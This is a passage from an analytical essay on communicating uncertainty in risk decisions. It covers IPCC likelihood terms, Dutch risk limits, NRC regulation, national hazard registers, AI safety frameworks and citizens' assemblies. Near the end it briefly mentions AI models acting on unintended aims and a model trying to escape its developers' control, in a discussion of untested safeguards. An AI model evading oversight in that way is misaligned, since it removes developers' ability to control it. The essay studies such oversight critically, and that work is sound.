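The "Low" is a judgement of how useful the forecast was for decisions. Funtowicz and Ravetz thought even a more precise figure would have been ineffective, because so little was known about the policy options.

The notation gives critics more to examine than a range does, because they can dispute one score without rejecting the rest. A research funder can also use a low score for data to decide where to spend money. But two of the four scores measure what colleagues think, so a community that agrees for bad reasons will score its own estimates higher. Almost anyone would give Evan Hubinger's estimate that the chance of extinction is above 10% low scores for theory and data. Its score for acceptance would depend on whether the peers were safety researchers or other computer scientists. Readers should therefore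 look at the scores separately and not add them up.

Sometimes the best label is a word rather than a number. Funtowicz and Ravetz describe Michael Thompson's work on deforestation in the Himalayas, where official estimates of how much wood each person burned differed by a factor of 67, but Thompson found that everyone agreed the problem was serious. Funtowicz and Ravetz thought "serious" was a better guide for policy than any of the precise figures. It certainly avoided false precision, although people can agree that a problem is serious and all be wrong.

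### Confidence and likelihood in climate reports

The IPCC uses one scale for how likely something is and another for how good the evidence is. Likelihood terms stand for ranges of probability. The IPCC judges confidence, from very low to very high, by the strength of the evidence and how far scientists agree. For example, it has written that a collapse of the Atlantic Ocean's main circulation this century is "very unlikely", with "high confidence". Both coins at the start of this section would be "about as likely as not" to land heads, but only the first would deserve high confidence.

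The scales leave authors with a lot of discretion. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) surveyed IPCC authors about the panel's 2010 guidance. 81% of physical scientists said they followed it always or very frequently, compared with about half of social scientists, life scientists and engineers. Only 16 physical scientists answered, so the difference is uncertain. Authors also gave wider probability ranges for the same likelihood term when it came with medium confidence instead of high. They seem not to have kept the two scales separate, and Kause and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which some authors treated them as interchangeable.

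The guidance also tells authors to give an event a likelihood only if their confidence is high or very high. This keeps poorly supported probabilities out of the reports, but a poorly understood catastrophe may then get no likelihood, much as rapid ice flow got no number in 2007. Authors are supposed to describe the evidence in words instead, but readers who look only at the numbers will miss that description.

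Even a stated likelihood may not mean the same thing each time. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, argues that the panel's likelihood terms describe only how compatible the evidence is with a claim according to some method. They don't express frequencies or degrees of belief, he argues, because the panel uses both frequentist and Bayesian statistics to calculate them. If he is right, an official can't safely multiply an IPCC likelihood by a cost, as in the policy example above.

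Readers also introduce errors when they interpret verbal expressions of probability. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 people at an American university to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and say what probabilities the sentences were meant to convey. Some saw only the verbal terms, some could also open the IPCC's table of definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each term. The table below combines the first two groups.

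| Term | IPCC meaning | Median reading, no numbers in the sentence | Median reading, numbers in the sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence contained no numbers, participants' median estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" were the same. A quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Access to the table of definitions hardly helped. Only 6% of participants who could open it gave a range for "very likely" that fell entirely within the official one, compared with 3% of those who couldn't.

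Budescu and colleagues reworded four sentences to get enough examples of the unlikely terms, which produced some confusing double negatives, such as "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue". A reader who missed the "not" would have given much too high a number. However, they found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, so the wording probably doesn't explain the whole result.

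A larger study, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* by Budescu, Por and colleagues, found the same pattern in 25 samples of people across 24 countries. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that nearly 11,000 people gave usable answers, and that every sample read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers beside the words again helped. Budescu also proposed new definitions based on how Americans normally use the terms. These matched about 40% of British and Australian readings, compared with 26% for the IPCC's definitions, so most readers would still have misunderstood.

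In climate reports, this error can make well-supported warnings sound weaker. For a rare catastrophe, it has the opposite effect, since a reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 33% will be far too worried. The IPCC's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%, so it groups very different probabilities together, as the bottom row of a risk matrix does. Budescu recommends printing a range beside every term and narrowing it where the evidence allows. Someone writing a collider safety report could then use "exceptionally unlikely (less than 1 in 50 million)", but would have to explain where that limit came from.

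## What numbers and qualitative judgements do in government and company decisions

Somebody still has to approve or refuse a particular chemical plant, reactor or AI system, however carefully analysts describe their uncertainty. Governments and companies differ in how much they base that decision on numerical estimates.

### A legal limit on risk

Dutch planners use a numerical limit when deciding what people may build near hazardous sites. *The Environmental Quality Decree of the Netherlands* (2020) defines location-specific risk as the yearly chance that an accident would kill an unprotected person who never left a given spot. Planners may not allow new houses or schools where that chance exceeds one in a million, although for some buildings they may accept one in 100,000 for up to three years.

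A limit like this works only if analysts agree where it falls. The teams that assessed the same ammonia store would have put the one-in-a-million line between 820 and 1,676 metres away. A Dutch comparison from 2001 also found large differences between consultants. The government therefore settled on one method and one computer program in 2006, and made the program compulsory in 2008. Uijt de Haag, Gooijer and colleagues (2013) reviewed the first five years in *Evaluation of the Use of the Prescribed Quantitative Risk Assessment Method*. They work for RIVM, the public health institute that maintains the method, but were frank about its faults.

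The main benefit is that people can check the calculation. Officials have the same program as the company's consultant and receive the input files. They sometimes find that the figures in a report differ from those in the files. Companies and officials also argue less than before.

Consultants now all start from the same assumptions, so agreement between them is no longer evidence that they are right. Analysts collected most of the failure rates in the 1980s from data going back to the 1960s, and they didn't always record where the data came from. Uijt de Haag and colleagues warn that users may now take the results as accurate and forget the uncertainty.

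The uncertainty matters because the limit is all-or-nothing. The method uses only three scenarios for an accident at a storage tank: the tank releases everything at once, empties in ten minutes, or leaks through a 10-millimetre hole. With so few scenarios, the calculated risk can stay almost level for hundreds of metres. In an invented example, the risk falls steadily from 1.1 in a million at 300 metres to 0.9 in a million at 600 metres, so the line where it equals one in a million lies at 450 metres. If the assumed failure rate rises by 10%, the line moves to about 590 metres. That 10% change, which is far smaller than the disagreements over the ammonia store, determines whether anyone can build on a strip of land 140 metres wide.

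Fixed failure rates also make it hard to reward a company for preventing accidents. If it fits better valves, its calculated risk stays the same unless it can justify a different rate. The program is also slow to incorporate new science, because updating it means changing the law and working out who would lose building land. In five years, companies made only two requests to use another model. Officials could reject one immediately because it lacked information. The other, which predicted shorter flames at a gas plant, needed an extensive investigation, and approval depended on whether competitors could use the model too.

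A standard method also did not remove the need for skill. By 2010 about 190 organisations had a licence for the program, which required one employee to take a four-day course. Together they carried out only about 250 assessments a year, so most users had little practice, and the quality of their work varied greatly.

Dutch law sets a limit on the calculated risk to an individual near a hazard such as a storage tank, but it sets no numerical limit for accidents that could kill many people at once. Planners must consider the chance that ten or more people will die, but they judge for themselves what chance is acceptable. They do this within areas based mostly on how far a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could reach, regardless of its probability. A plan always complies if it keeps homes and workplaces out of these areas, guarantees protective measures, or limits how many people are there.

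### Probabilities as one reason among several

American reactor regulators give probabilities a smaller role. The NRC's *White Paper on Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation* (1999) distinguishes "risk-based" decisions, which depend only on calculated results, from "risk-informed" ones, which weigh those results alongside other considerations. The NRC declined to endorse the risk-based approach, partly because an assessment may leave something out.

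Another consideration is defence in depth, which means several layers of protection so that safety never depends on one alone. Traditional rules also require a plant to survive a fixed list of accidents, such as a broken cooling pipe. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, these rules cover what can happen and how bad it would be, but the likelihood is only implicit in the choice of accidents. A probabilistic assessment covers many more accidents and ranks them, and regulators can use it to see how much the result depends on a given assumption.

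The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) explains how to combine numbers and qualitative judgements when an owner wants to change a nuclear plant. The change must comply with existing rules unless the owner requests an exemption. It must preserve defence in depth and adequate safety margins, and any increase in risk must be small. The owner should then monitor the change's effects.

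Suppose an owner wants to remove a diesel pump that backs up two electric ones. An analyst who overlooks causes that could disable both electric pumps at once will conclude that they almost never fail together, and so that the diesel pump adds almost no protection. An official who relied only on this flawed calculation might approve the removal, but would probably refuse if they also required different kinds of protection.

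This approach is less predictable than a limit. Nobody can calculate how much defence in depth is enough, so the owner and a local campaigner cannot work out the answer in advance and both have to persuade the NRC's staff. The NRC accepted that it could in theory have been more permissive about increases in risk, but it chose to be strict because of the uncertainties and because new safety problems kept emerging.

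The balance has since shifted towards calculation. According to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), the NRC affirmed an optional set of rules for new reactors on 25 March 2026, during a wider revision of its regulations ordered by the president. *Part 53* gives a prominent role to probabilistic assessment or other systematic methods. Applicants who use these rules don't have to meet the single failure criterion, which requires safety systems to work even if any one component fails, however unlikely that failure is. They can also propose sites in population centres of more than about 25,000 people, if they weigh the risk to society against the benefits.

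The NRC's reason is that the older rules suit today's water-cooled reactors, and many new designs would need exemptions from them. It still expects defence in depth. But engineers could apply the single failure criterion without knowing any failure rates, which was an advantage for a type of reactor with no operating record.

### Numbers and distrust

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials adopt strict numerical rules mainly when outsiders distrust them and they are too weak to rely on their own authority. He called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide." The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, developed detailed rules for comparing costs and benefits while railways, electricity companies and rival agencies were attacking its projects. French state engineers had higher standing and could keep more discretion.

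The Dutch limit fits this account fairly well. A small change in a calculated distance can cost a landowner a lot of money, and a fixed method gives officials an answer that doesn't look like their own opinion. The method also makes it harder for them to favour a large employer, so the impartiality is partly real.

But fear of the public can also make an organisation avoid numbers. NASA stopped calculating the odds of a safe return from the Moon because its administrator feared the consequences if they became public, and CERN's physicists avoided the word "probability". Judging from these few cases, officials under suspicion prefer numbers that settle an argument to those that might start one.

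### National lists of hazards

A national government has to compare floods, pandemics and cyberattacks, even though they share no engineering model. The United Kingdom's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the register as semi-quantitative, because officials score each hazard on standard scales and plot it on a matrix of likelihood and impact. Ministers can then compare very different hazards on one page, and local councils can see why the government wants them to prepare for some before others.

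The register's scales are coarse at the catastrophic end. In the 2023 edition, the top band for deaths began at 1,000, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people would score the same for deaths as the register's worst-case pandemic scenario, with up to 840,000 deaths.

In *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, published in December 2021, a House of Lords committee criticised the assessment behind the register. Its members thought officials looked too few years ahead, treated hazards separately although one disaster can set off another, and neglected unlikely but extreme events. They also objected to the secrecy, since outside experts can't challenge an assessment they haven't seen. They wanted the government to pay more attention to the country's vulnerabilities, which is good advice where probabilities are doubtful. A hospital needs backup power whether a storm or a hacker cuts off its electricity,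 so its managers can prepare without working out which is more likely.

A 2022 US law required an assessment of global catastrophic risks, which the research organisation RAND carried out. Its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) covers asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and AI. Scientists can use craters and telescope surveys to estimate how often large asteroids strike, but they have no similar record for a war between nuclear powers or a disaster caused by AI. RAND declined to quantify some of the risks that depend on human choices, but it described what makes them worse, including rapid technological change and weak international cooperation. Officials can try to address these factors, but the descriptions don't help them decide whether AI deserves more money than asteroids. As with the ice sheets in the 2007 climate report, readers who look only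 at the numbers may overlook hazards that weren't quantified.

*Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a US National Academies report requested by Congress, examines how analysts could assess the risk of nuclear war but does not give a probability. Hostile leaders are harder to model than equipment such as pumps, because each leader acts on guesses about the other and may change course after reading the analysis. An event tree can still be useful because analysts have to state their assumptions to draw one, such as whether a leader would believe a false warning of attack. Other people can then dispute those assumptions without agreeing on any number.

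Official documents about a disaster can also give the false impression that somebody is able to deal with it. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke described "fantasy documents", plans for disasters that the planners had no good evidence they could control. Before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, the oil industry had plans for cleaning up a huge spill, although nobody had ever recovered most of the oil from such a spill at sea. American officials had plans for delivering the post after a nuclear war, for which nobody can hold a realistic drill. Clarke thought such plans served mainly to reassure people. This doesn't apply to all planning, because a town can test its evacuation plan with a drill.

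### Thresholds and verbal ratings for AI

The European Union published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI law. Signatories with the most advanced models agree to estimate the probability and severity of certain large-scale harms, including cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI. They may express these estimates as ranges of probability and of damage in euros, as a single word such as "moderate" or "critical", or as a matrix. This flexibility makes it possible to rate harms that have never happened, but it also allows two companies to comply with ratings that can't be compared.

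Companies' frameworks mostly set thresholds for what an AI system can do. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at this level.

"Critical" sounds like a rating of risk, but it describes a capability. Touzet and colleagues argue that capabilities are sources of risk and that test scores are only inputs to a risk estimate. They cite a formula by Wisakanto and colleagues that shows what else the estimate needs:

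P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

Suppose two companies have models with the same dangerous capability, so the first term is 1 for both. One company admits only a few vetted testers and estimates the chance of misuse at 1%. The other lets anyone use its model and estimates the chance at 50%. If misuse causes serious harm one time in ten, the risks are 0.1% and 5%, but both models get the same capability rating.

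Thresholds let a company test a model for a capability before release and decide in advance which safeguards that capability would require, without first settling the probability of a catastrophe. The company can also explain publicly why it is holding a product back. However, a framework covers only the harms that the company has listed, and the people who write the thresholds, run the tests and approve the safeguards may all work for the company that wants to sell the model. A one-word rating also doesn't show whether those people disagreed.

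In 2026 Anthropic rated as "low" the risk of misalignment, meaning that its models will act on aims their developers did not intend. A company can support such a rating with a written argument, which critics can challenge step by step, as they can't with a bare percentage. But one reader may take "low" to mean 1 in 20 and another 1 in 100,000. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade above 10%. The two judgements don't contradict each other, because the rating covers particular models and Hubinger's estimate covers any AI that anyone builds in those ten years. Still, someone who read only the rating wouldn't know that he was so worried.

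Clarke's criticism could also apply to AI companies' safeguards. A plan for stopping a model that tries to escape its developers' control offers only reassurance unless skilled people have tried and failed to defeat the safeguards.

Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work for SaferAI, describe one alternative, in which developers would model the whole path from an AI system to harm, independent experts would audit the model, and regulators would compare the result with a limit fixed in advance. In all five industries they examined, including aviation and finance, people combine probabilities with fixed requirements. For example, an aircraft manufacturer must show that a plane can still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however rare that is. Touzet and colleagues want similar guarantees against the worst outcomes from AI, but accept that developers can't yet give strong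 ones because they don't understand how the systems they train work internally.

The Dutch experience suggests that a compulsory method for AI might make companies' estimates easier to compare and check, but it could also put early guesses into law while the technology changed every few months. Someone would also have to choose the limit, a decision Touzet and colleagues leave to democratic deliberation.

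### Who decides which risks to take

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, want the public involved in much more than choosing limits. They criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which they consider the dominant way of studying existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known definition of existential catastrophe includes a permanent failure to reach the highest feasible level of technology. By that definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress would be a catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp think few people would agree, though they admit that researchers need to survey the public to find out.

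The definition of existential catastrophe can affect policy. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six. Journalists have repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction, which is only one kind. Ord thought AI was the largest danger, but he recommended research into making it safe rather than a halt to its development. Someone who did not count slower progress as catastrophic might prefer a halt. Cremer and Kemp object that figures like Ord's make personal intuitions look objective.

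Cremer and Kemp give three reasons for democratic control. Humanity's future concerns everybody, so anyone who wants to exclude most people from decisions about it needs a very good argument. Diverse groups also judge better than uniform ones. And voters would block extreme measures, such as sacrificing a billion living people for a tiny increase in the chance of a vast future civilisation. They want researchers from more varied backgrounds, surveys of the public, and citizens' assemblies that would consider policies before governments adopt them.

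The claim about better judgement is the least convincing. It relies on a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a diverse group of problem-solvers can beat a group of individually better ones. But these problem-solvers, like the people solving Rae and Alexander's riddles, can recognise a better answer when one of them finds it, and people discussing the chance of extinction can't. Diversity may still help if people's mistakes cancel out in the average of their estimates, but nobody can check whether they do.

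The evidence that voters restrain risk-taking is mixed. Cremer and Kemp point out that democracies prevent famines and that the public has little enthusiasm for using nuclear weapons, but they also describe how the United States gave its president sole power to launch those weapons. They cite the public's caution about nuclear power and genetically modified crops as evidence that people care about catastrophes, though many critics consider this caution excessive. If the critics are right, it could itself do harm, for example by keeping coal plants open.

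The argument from fairness is much stronger because it doesn't require citizens to be good at estimating risks. People who will bear a risk have a claim to help decide whether it is worth taking.

Deliberation is slow, however. Climate Assembly UK brought together 108 people over six weekends in 2020, and an AI company could release a new model before an assembly had finished discussing the previous one. Citizens could instead set limits in advance, as Adrian Kent proposed for physics experiments, and leave officials to apply them. American officials never set such a limit for research on altered viruses.

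Assembly members also can't check a fault tree or a hacking test themselves, so they depend on specialists to explain it. Whoever chooses the specialists can influence the outcome, just as the choice of experts can determine the result of a survey. Organisers can invite specialists who disagree, but they still have to decide which dissenters are credible.

Some members will also have more influence than others. In *Against Deliberation* (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders cited studies of American juries in which men and people with higher-status jobs tended to talk more. A confident engineer could similarly dominate an assembly, while people like the Cumbrian farmers, who kept their doubts about Sellafield private, might say little. Organisers can reduce this problem with small groups, trained facilitators and private votes before and after the discussion. They can at least compare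 the votes to see whether people moved towards the views of those who spoke most.
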